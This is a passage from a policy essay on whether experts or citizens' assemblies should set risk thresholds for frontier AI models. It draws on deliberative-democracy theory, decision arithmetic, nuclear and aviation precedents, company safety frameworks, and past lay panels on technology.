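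Legislators could set these limits themselves, and in most countries they would have to pass them into law anyway. Asking an assembly first makes sense because legislators in the governing party may want broad powers for their own minister. People drawn by lot have less reason to want this, since they return to private life when the work is over.

### From advice to binding power

How much an assembly would change depends on whether anyone has to follow its conclusions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out six "Democracy Levels", modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, for grading how much power an authority has handed over to a democratic process. The table applies these levels to rules for emergency blocks.

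| Level | What the assembly does | Rules for emergency blocks |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | A minister writes the rules |
| L1 | Informs | The minister asks for recommendations and uses them as he or she likes |
| L2 | Specifies | The assembly writes rules that take effect unless the minister amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | Binds | The rules take effect unless they are unlawful or unworkable |
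| L4 | Binds, and meets automatically | A new assembly meets whenever a model passes a certain benchmark, even if the minister would rather it didn't |
| L5 | Governs the process too | Democratic bodies also decide when assemblies meet and how they work |

By these definitions, the global assembly in Landemore's August plan would have only modest power, at L1, because governments could interpret its text however they liked, even though the text is called a constitution.

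Ovadya and colleagues do not think a higher level is always better. If the members are unrepresentative or badly informed, or somebody has manipulated the process, a binding verdict makes a bad decision harder to undo. They also ask whether the authority can legally bind itself, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it. A country that has never held an assembly on AI would probably be unwise to start at L3.

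### The people who were not drawn

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher who favours public deliberation, opposes giving assemblies binding power. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that binding power would require everyone else to defer blindly to the members. The members resemble the population at first, but after several weekends of evidence they may have changed their minds, as the process intends, and then they no longer resemble the population on the question they are deciding. Someone who was not chosen and still disagrees cannot assume that attending would have changed their mind too, because people with different values can draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

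Brennan and Freiman also stress in *Demographic Tokenism in Lottocracy* how few people a lottery puts in power. With 1,000 seats in the global assembly for some 8.2 billion people, each person would have about a one in 8 million chance of getting one.

One reply is that people already defer to legislators and juries, though voters can remove legislators and a jury decides only one case. Tang gives a more practical reply in remarks published by Taiwan's digital ministry, moda, describing the lottery as a way to save time and accepting that it leaves most people out. Tang would therefore add open meetings to inform the assembly, and more direct democracy.

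A referendum on the assembly's proposal answers most of Lafont's objection, because the public makes the final decision. But referendums aren't practical for a threshold that changes every quarter, and nobody knows how to hold one for the whole world. Lafont welcomes assemblies that inform or challenge the wider public debate, so her objection hardly applies to L1. It is most serious for a global assembly with binding power and no referendum.

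### Organisers and experts

Whoever runs an assembly chooses the question, the briefing papers and the witnesses. This is a particular problem for the first stage of Landemore's August plan, because OpenAI, Google and Meta have the only platforms that could consult so many people so quickly. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent. Landemore suggests having several models debate each other and letting the later human stages correct the result, but the companies would still be hosting a consultation about limits on themselves.

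Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* contains a plan with a similar weakness. A representative council of 100 Americans would select three constitutions for AI models from candidates drafted by others, including the labs. Experts from government and industry would compile the materials for the members' three months of training. Even if the members were independent, they could have only the industry's options to choose from.

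Michigan shows what can happen when members with real power rely on experts. In 2018 its voters moved the drawing of electoral districts from politicians to a commission whose members are chosen through three rounds of random draws. The commission is close to L4 because the state constitution requires it to convene after each census and its members have the final word.

In *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?*, Bagenstos (2026) judges the first cycle a success overall. Most members were outsiders, and their maps were very fair to both parties. But their voting-rights experts wrongly told them to keep the Black share of the voting-age population in certain districts between 35% and 45%. The members followed this advice against their own judgement and over loud objections from Detroit residents. A federal court then struck down several Detroit-area districts as unconstitutional racial gerrymanders.

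Bagenstos helped draft the reform, so he has some interest in calling it a success, but he is frank about this flaw. The rules kept party insiders away but put no similar constraints on experts. The commission hired only one outside voting-rights lawyer and treated its general counsel as the enforcer of that lawyer's advice. An AI assembly could easily repeat this mistake by relying on a single team of biosecurity specialists. It should at least have a budget to hire experts who disagree, and its members should know that they may reject advice if they explain why.

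### Nobody to vote out, and nobody who has to listen

Voters cannot punish the members of an assembly for a bad decision. In the Denizen podcast episode *Citizens Assemblies*, Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemNext, replies that members do not need campaign money or another term, so lobbyists have less to offer them. This is a good point about corruption, but members are still not accountable in Bovens's sense, because they face no consequences for being careless or wrong.

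L2 deals with this better than L3 does. The assembly's rules could take effect unless the legislature votes them down in public and gives its reasons. Assembly members would still not face elections, but voters could punish legislators for accepting bad rules or rejecting good ones. The rules would also be harder to ignore than advice, which is usually ignored. President Macron, for example, promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter" and then dropped some of them.

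In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online participation schemes can have the weakness Arnstein saw in consultation, unless the institution in charge commits to the result.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object that research on AI and democracy concentrates on random selection and deliberation and neglects the lasting publics that democracy depends on. An assembly disperses after a limited period, while a trade union or protest movement can still press a minister the following year, when the assembly's report has been forgotten. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell rejects the cynical explanation that assemblies are just for show, because many of their supporters sincerely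 believe in them. But sincerity gives them no leverage over a government, and an assembly would have a much better chance of being heard with an organised movement behind it.

### Whose public?

A national assembly would leave out most of the people a frontier model can harm. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this is hard to apply, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which nobody knows beforehand. Before a vote on a risk threshold, for example, it is unclear whether the outcome will expose Kenyans to a new disease or delay a vaccine they need.

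Goodin concludes that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect. This would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. He recognises that this is impractical, so he also considers alternatives, such as limiting what a country may do to outsiders.

The case for national electorates is that they already have parliaments, courts and police, and can vote out the people who set their country's rules. No electorate could remove a global assembly. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance, partly avoids this problem by also supporting local assemblies on decisions that affect a particular community.

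National electorates are a weaker answer when one country's decision takes effect everywhere. Hassabis's standards body would be American, as are most frontier developers. If it blocked a model, the developer might well withhold it worldwide, and no foreign parliament could order the release of software that runs on American servers. If it approved the model, other governments could ban it at home, but their bans would not stop a virus that someone abroad had engineered with it. The June order was an even clearer case because it applied specifically to foreign nationals, who cannot vote in US elections.

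So people outside the US have a strong claim to a say in decisions about epidemics and worldwide withdrawals, and a much weaker claim to one in how a chatbot talks to Americans. A US-led body could meet part of that claim by giving foreign members seats on its board and publishing the reasons for its decisions so that other governments could challenge them. It would still be an American body, and China would be unlikely to accept its decisions on Chinese models.

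Landemore and Tang's assembly is meant to avoid this, but it could hardly recruit 170 people in China without the government's permission. The other members could not know whether those 170 felt free to disagree with their government.

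## Whether a threshold is a technical finding or a value judgement

People who want experts to set risk thresholds and people who want citizens to set them disagree first about what a threshold is. It makes little sense to ask a citizens' assembly to set a threshold if it is a fact about a model, but experts have no special claim to choose it if it expresses how much danger people are willing to live with. Most thresholds contain some of each, and simple arithmetic helps to separate them.

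### Questions that science can't answer

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Finding out with 95% confidence would take about eight billion mice. Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Measuring it directly would require running about a thousand reactors for ten thousand years.

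The chance that an AI model will help somebody start an epidemic is trans-scientific in the same way. Engineers can at least estimate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Terrorists are harder to model because they choose their methods and may change them after reading about the safeguards. Weinberg thought a scientist's first duty in such debates was to make clear where the science ends.

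The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that values matter even when data is plentiful. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

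Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report a probability and leave the decision to somebody else, without accepting or rejecting any hypothesis. Rudner had already answered this objection by arguing that reporting a probability of 0.4% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.4%. His answer seems hasty, since a scientist can also report how unsure the 0.4% is.

Heather Douglas gave a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that researchers have to classify their evidence before they can calculate anything from it. Pathologists who examined liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant, disagreed about which growths were cancerous. A later review sponsored by the paper industry found fewer cancers in the same slides. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide has to lean towards "harmless", which makes it more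 likely that dioxin will hurt people, or towards "cancer", which makes it more likely that companies will pay for needless precautions.

AI testers face the same problem. Suppose graders read 200 virus protocols that novices wrote with a model's help, and find 12 that would clearly work and 10 that are borderline. The success rate is 6% without the borderline protocols and 11% with them, so if the threshold is 8%, the result depends on the graders' leanings. Publishing both figures would largely solve the problem in this case, but a long evaluation involves hundreds of such choices, and nobody can publish every combination. Jeffrey's division of labour is still a good aim, as long as the experts' half isn't presented as free of values.

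### The threshold as a ratio

*Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues, points out that people accept options, each with benefits and costs as well as risks, rather than risks in isolation. A patient may sensibly take a drug with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing her if she has a deadly disease, but not if she has a headache. So whether a given level of risk is acceptable depends on the benefits and costs that come with it.

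A simple rule shows what this means for AI. An authority has to release a model or block it. Let *p* be the probability that releasing it causes a disaster, *L* the loss if that happens, and *B* the benefit that people give up if the authority blocks it. On average, releasing the model is worth *B* − *pL* and blocking it is worth 0. The authority should therefore block when

*p* × *L* > *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B*/*L*.

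The threshold is *B*/*L*. Safety tests provide evidence about *p*, but *p* does not appear in the threshold at all.

Suppose two people agree that the benefit is worth 1 unit. One thinks the disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as losing the benefit, so her threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. The other thinks it would be 100 times as bad, so his threshold is 1%. Evaluators judge that the model has a 0.4% chance of causing the disaster. The first person blocks the release because she expects a loss of 4 units, and the second allows it because he expects a loss of 0.4. Both accept the evaluators' estimate, but they weigh the disaster against the benefit differently, and more virology would not resolve that disagreement.

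*B* and *L* have factual parts too. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people would die, and economists can estimate what a delay would cost. But somebody still has to compare those deaths with, say, a cancer drug that arrives a year late, and expertise in epidemics doesn't settle which matters more.

Experts can estimate *p*, say how uncertain the estimate is, and advise on how to reduce that uncertainty. Suppose the 0.4% is an average of two possibilities. The evaluators think there is an 80% chance that the safeguards work, which would make *p* 0.05%, and a 20% chance that they don't, which would make it 1.8%. One more test would show which is true. Both people would then release the model if the safeguards worked and block it if they didn't.

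| | If *L* = 1,000 | If *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice without the test | Block, worth 0 | Release, worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Testing first | 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.76 |
| What the test is worth | 0.4 | 0.16 |

So both of them should want the test if its expense and delay together take away less than 0.16 units, about a sixth of the model's benefit. People who will never settle on the same threshold can still agree to wait for better evidence, which is a good reason to fund capable testers whoever sets the threshold.

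### Where the ratio fails

The rule needs a value for *p*, and sometimes the experts have no good way of choosing one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may produce only "a very broad plausible range". If the range runs from 0.01% to 5%, both thresholds above lie inside it. An average would give the authority a number, but it would hide how little anyone knew. The paper recommends wide safety margins instead. Choosing how wide to make them is partly a judgement about *B* and *L*.

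This rule is a form of cost-benefit analysis, which Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues consider poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). One alternative, used in climate planning, is robust decision making, in which planners test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them. This method might favour releasing a frontier model only to vetted laboratories over banning it or releasing it fully. But hardly anyone has tried it on frontier AI, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as "tolerably well".

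The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Imagine a release that is worth $10 billion to a company and its customers but has a 0.1% chance of causing an epidemic that costs people in poor countries $5 trillion. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the rule favours release, although the people who bear the risk get almost none of the benefit. Majone would leave this kind of decision to an elected majority, but most of the people at risk would have no vote in the country that made it.

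Irreversibility causes a different problem, because an official can lift a block but nobody can take back an open model or a virus once it is released. Often the alternative to releasing a model now is to wait and decide later. In the testing example, even the more relaxed person did better by waiting, though the model was well below her threshold. And if the possible loss is human extinction, some people will put *L* so high that *B*/*L* is close to zero, and the rule would then forbid nearly everything, including models that almost everyone considers harmless.

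### How Britain got its nuclear figures

Nuclear power is the usual example of a dangerous technology with explicit risk thresholds. Britain's thresholds go back to a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, which Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, held from 1983 to 1985. The inquiry sat for 340 days, and objectors could cross-examine the industry's experts. Layfield supported the reactor but recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power stations was tolerable.

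The HSE set out limits on risk in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988), invited comments, and published a revised version in 1992. For members of the public, it treated a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

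The upper figure of 1 in 10,000 came largely from a comparison with dangers people already lived with, since it was roughly the yearly risk of dying on British roads. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, proposed the same upper limit on similar grounds. Such comparisons show which risks people tolerate, which may differ from the risks they would agree to if asked.

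These figures are the yearly chance that one particular person dies, typically someone who lives close to the plant. Ziosi and colleagues give them "per plant-year", which would make them the chance that a plant kills somebody in a given year. If 50,000 people each faced a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, about five of them would die every year. A plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing somebody in a given year would be far safer, with about one death every 10,000 years.

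The difference would be very large for AI, because a frontier model could endanger nearly everyone. A "broadly acceptable" annual risk of 1 in a million for each of 8.2 billion people comes to 8,200 expected deaths a year. Few people would accept that many deaths from an AI model just because it met the nuclear standard.

Nuclear regulators have separate figures for accidents that kill many people at once. In its *Safety Assessment Principles*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets an upper target of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people. Starr also distinguished individual from societal risk, and thought that democracies used a mixture of the two. Anyone who proposes a risk threshold for AI has to decide how much weight to give each. The *B*/*L* rule doesn't help with this, because it treats a thousand separate deaths and one disaster that kills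 a thousand people as equally bad.

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, draw a broader lesson from Starr, who thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. They accuse AI companies of making that decision themselves. Their paper is mainly about military AI, but the accusation applies to civilian models too.

The British history partly supports them. Objectors got a long public hearing, which led directly to the guidelines. But HSE officials chose the figures, and Parliament never voted on 1 in 10,000. This was consultation on Arnstein's ladder, though the public had a much better chance than usual to question the experts.

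### How AI developers choose theirs

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", and to take advice from trusted outsiders while doing so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by then against 65 criteria, most of them from older high-risk industries. One criterion was whether a company consults the public or seeks guidance from regulators when it decides how much risk to accept.

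| Company | Consulting the public or regulators | Setting a risk tolerance | Whole framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 7% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 16% | 33% |
| G42 | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Meta | 0% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 4% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 0% | 7% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 13% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 9% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 3% | 10% |
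| Cohere | 0% | 3% | 8% |

Google DeepMind received the highest score, 10%, for mentioning high-quality research and information from industry forums, but it had not promised to consult the public.

These scores cover only what companies wrote in their frameworks, and a company may have consulted people without mentioning it there. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the scoring. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Still, a promise to consult is easy to write, and eleven of the twelve companies scored nothing for it. In one survey of experts, between 51% and 78% wanted third parties to set thresholds. Those experts opposed leaving the job to developers, but a third party could be a regulator, a citizens' assembly or an auditor paid by the developer.

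Stelling and colleagues also found that no company stated its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's figures for misuse were more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion. Both companies had therefore given figures for *L*, which differed by a factor of ten or more, but neither had said what probability of such a disaster it would accept.

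Instead, most developers use capability thresholds, which treat a model's abilities as a proxy for risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that an ability shows only that a harm is possible. Its likelihood also depends on factors outside the model, such as the number of attackers and what they can already do. A company that sets its threshold at "meaningful" help for a novice has still accepted some chance of an epidemic, but it hasn't disclosed that chance and may not know it.

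Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with what people can do without AI, the company's previous model, or the models that competitors already sell. This makes some sense for a single company. If a rival offers an equally dangerous model, withholding its own may prevent very little harm, and the *p* in the rule should count only the harm that its release would cause. This reasoning appears in the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI had a similar clause.

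The trouble is that every company can reason like this in turn. Take a rule that a new model may be at most 10% riskier than the riskiest one on sale. After 20 releases, each of which obeys the rule, the risk may have grown by a factor of

1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7.

Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that shifting baselines could have this "boiling frog" effect, with the total risk rising unnoticed. A fixed baseline, such as the state of the world before any of these models existed, would avoid it. A regulator with authority over all the companies would also avoid it, because it could consider what would happen if none of them released such a model, an outcome no single company can bring about. The choice of baseline therefore depends partly on who is deciding, and the companies' usual choice suits a world in which nobody has authority over all of them.

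### Choosing the yardstick

Setting a threshold requires first deciding what to measure. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki wants the industry to use perplexity. Altman and Brockman adopted this measure on 30 November in their proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to assign a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token). If the words that actually come next had probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, then

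perplexity = (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. Predicting this text was about as hard for the model as choosing between four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

A limit on perplexity would have one clear advantage over the limits on computing power in current laws, because it would reflect improvements in training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at the evaluation group METR making this point, and considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

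Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, offered to work on shared measures, and called loss an excellent research tool. But he warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system for pacing AI would need to mitigate. Perplexity covers only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A lab could therefore obey a limit on perplexity and still make its models more capable.

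Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws around the world assumed progress came from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before they answer.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download and that have the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading closed models, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov is not sure it does. A lab that could no longer improve its pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so the true effect of a cap might well be smaller.

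This part of the dispute is technical, and better data could resolve it. But the labs also have a stake in the answer, because a limit on perplexity would hurt a lab that leads in pretraining more than one that leads in reinforcement learning. That is a reason not to let either lab choose the measure alone.

The choice between limiting perplexity and limiting virology scores is partly technical, but data alone can't settle it. It also depends on which benefits people are willing to give up and which dangers worry them. Perplexity reflects general ability, so limiting it would hold back a model's medical research along with its skill at making viruses. A limit on virology scores would leave most of the medical research alone but do nothing about dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

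Altman and Brockman accept that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But Constantin notes that they do not propose a first limit, or say who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to labs that didn't. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had already called for people around the world to decide democratically on bounds for AI systems, but said that the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

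### Lines that really are technical

Some thresholds follow from others by calculation, and experts should set those. In American aviation, according to Ziosi and colleagues, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody held a vote on this figure. Regulators started from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and attributed a tenth of these to failures in the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible failures of this kind, and divided the risk between them:

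10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The value judgement is that new aircraft should be no more dangerous than existing ones. Everything after that is engineering, except the round number of a hundred, which was a guess. A parliament would probably have done badly at choosing the final figure directly.

AI experts could do the same kind of work. If a legislature decided to accept at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic per year, experts could work out how well the safeguards had to perform and which test scores should trigger a closer look. They would have to revise those scores as models and tests changed, perhaps every few months, while the legislature's figure stayed the same.

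Experts can also decide the easy cases. If nearly everyone's threshold lies between 0.1% and 1%, nobody needs to consult the public about a model with a 0.001% chance of causing a disaster, or one with a 20% chance. Whose values count matters only for the models in between. If the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, every model with an estimate between 0.01% and 10% is open to dispute, so more accurate tests would leave fewer cases that depend on values.

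A few thresholds exist in nature. An epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average, and shrinks if each infects fewer, whatever anyone thinks. Frontier AI may have a threshold like this. OpenAI wants the first limit on perplexity to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and if that ability disappeared suddenly at some level, finding the level would be a job for scientists. But the ability seems more likely to fade gradually. Monitors that catch 99% of dangerous actions in one generation of models might catch 95% in the next and 80% in the one after, and somebody would have to decide how many missed actions were too many.

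## How well members of the public judge technical risks when given time and evidence

If a risk threshold is partly a value judgement, the public has a claim to help set it. But people can hardly say how large a chance of an epidemic they would accept if they misunderstand what a model can do or what a 0.4% chance means. Supporters of citizens' assemblies think a few weekends of hearing evidence can correct such misunderstandings. Governments and companies have tried this often enough, on AI and earlier technologies, to show in part whether it works.

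### Why sceptics expect panels to fail

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that nobody should have to obey the decisions of an incompetent group. If jurors convicted someone without listening to the evidence, their verdict would have no authority, and Brennan thinks voters impose similarly uninformed decisions on each other. Most voters know little about politics and have no selfish reason to learn more, because one vote almost never changes an election.

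Brennan therefore considers ways to give competence more weight. In one, everyone votes and takes a short quiz on basic political facts. Statisticians then estimate how the population, with its actual mix of ages, races and incomes, would have voted if everyone had got full marks. Brennan doubts that discussion would cure ignorance, citing research in which it made groups more extreme and let high-status members do most of the talking.

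People's judgments of risk also depend on how the options are worded. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. In one group, 72% preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 people to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When the researchers told another group that 400 people would die under the first programme, only 22% chose it. A panel on AI might likewise judge a model differently if told that its safeguards stop 98% of dangerous requests than if told that they let through one in fifty.

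If the sceptics are right, we should expect panel members to learn little, to reach a verdict that depends on who briefed them, and to be too quick to reject unfamiliar technology. The last prediction is the easiest to compare with the record.

### Gene splicing, embryos and reactors

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Some scientists feared that the work could create new diseases. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments, and the city manager appointed eight residents to a review board. They included a nurse who was also a nun, a man who ran a heating-oil business, a structural engineer and a doctor, and none of the eight worked with recombinant DNA.

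The board spent about 100 hours on the question and heard scientists argue both sides in a mock trial. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra safeguards such as a city biohazards committee. The council made this law the next month. No known epidemic followed, but this is weak evidence of good judgment because the danger was so rare. Stronger evidence is that eight outsiders understood the work well enough to add conditions that the federal guidelines lacked.

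Danish panels were sometimes less welcoming of new technology. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, ran "consensus conferences" with about 15 lay volunteers each. The volunteers prepared over two weekends, questioned experts in public for several days and wrote a joint report. After the first conference, on gene technology, parliament left genetic work on animals out of a national research programme. After another in 1989, it allowed food irradiation only for dried spices.

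The second case was not clearly a mistake, even though the World Health Organization considered irradiated food safe. A country with good refrigerators gains little from irradiation, and someone who expects a small benefit can reasonably refuse even a small risk.

In 2012 Britain's fertility regulator consulted the public on mitochondrial donation, which prevents some inherited diseases by giving an embryo a small amount of DNA from a third person. About 90 people of varied backgrounds discussed it with experts at workshops in three cities. They generally supported the treatment if it was safe enough and properly regulated. Most people who answered an open questionnaire opposed it, probably because campaigners were much more likely to fill it in. A separate panel of scientists judged whether the technique was safe enough. Parliament legalised it in 2015, and by July 2025 doctors had reported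 eight births.

In 2017, South Korea gave a citizen panel a decision similar to whether to block an AI release. President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel two half-built nuclear reactors, but his government let 471 citizens, chosen from a survey of 20,000, decide whether to finish them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gives their answers at each stage. Before they received any information, 57.0% of those who took a side wanted construction to resume. That share was 59.3% after the presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session. The undecided fell from about 36% of the panel to 3%. The government accepted the panel's decision and resumed construction.

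The evidence seems to have helped people make up their minds without pushing them towards either side. The government could not have saved money by using AI agents instead of real members. The same researchers built agents from the members' survey records, and the agents failed to reproduce either the members' starting opinions or the changes in them.

These cases contradict the prediction that lay people will reject whatever is new. They are weaker evidence that lay people estimate risks well, since nobody can check most of their answers.

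### Panels on AI

Recent panels have mostly dealt with how people should use AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the selection and proceedings of an assembly that a Swiss technical university held in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people drawn at random in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 volunteered for four days of meetings. A weighted lottery then picked 40 who together resembled the population in age, sex, education and politics.

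The lottery corrected some of the bias among volunteers. People on the political right made up 11.2% of those who answered the questionnaire, 6.8% of the volunteers and 8.1% of the final group. The lottery could not correct for whatever made the other 97% of those invited stay away.

Members heard two national politicians, a speaker from a civic technology group and Marcel Salathé of the AI Center itself. Their 20 non-binding proposals included a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a label for work made by humans. They also wanted lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as one example. That request may well be sensible, and members rated the organisers as highly neutral, but the assembly would be more convincing if a likely beneficiary had not hosted it and supplied a main speaker.

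Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a larger project, in which 503 people in the US and India discussed AI agents online in November 2025. The project's six company partners included Microsoft and Meta. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but were open to those too with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action first. This resembles the Cambridge board's conditional yes. A month earlier, the lab had held *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, in which 254 people discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, housing and health care.

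Local governments have asked narrower questions. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* describes how 29 residents of Snohomish County, near Seattle, spent about 40 hours in spring 2026 on rules for the county's own use of AI. In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, 78 residents met on eight days between April and June and recommended a care chatbot. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* reports that 7.5% of the 5,000 people invited had applied to take part.

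Earlier projects were broader and often shorter. During Belgium's presidency of the EU Council in 2024, 60 Belgians chosen by lot spent three weekends on the EU's approach to AI and produced nine general messages for politicians. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants heard from no experts, so the experiment measured what they already thought. Anthropic trained a research model on the result. Ovadya and colleagues report that the company later used one of the public's clauses to train a released model.

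In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out "democratic inputs to AI". *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes one team's work. The team had members of the public discuss how a chatbot should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars, used GPT-4 to turn points of agreement into draft rules, and revised these with experts and the public. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the final versions. That is impressive agreement on touchy subjects, but a process that selects for common ground tends to find it, and popular advice about vaccines may still be bad. OpenAI later surveyed about 1,000 people and in August 2025 changed parts of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

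### How much people learn, and how far they move

The best published figures come from a deliberative poll that Meta and Stanford held over a weekend in October 2023. Such polls survey a sample of the public before and after they read balanced material, talk in small groups and question experts. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) covers 1,545 participants in four countries and 1,108 people in control groups, who answered both surveys without deliberating. The table gives the share of participants who answered correctly, averaged over five questions about chatbots.

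| Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 30% | 34% |
| Germany | 36% | 48% |
| Spain | 35% | 45% |
| United States | 41% | 50% |

People learned something, but not a lot. The largest gain was in knowing what it means when a chatbot "hallucinates" (makes something up), and even then only half the Americans got it right. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in the forum a year later, in five other countries, also came to understand some facts about AI better but still found hallucinations and other technical points hard. Brennan could fairly ask whether people who struggle to understand hallucinations are ready for a report on virology protocols.

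To see whether the 2023 forum changed opinions, the researchers compared how far participants and controls had moved:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before).

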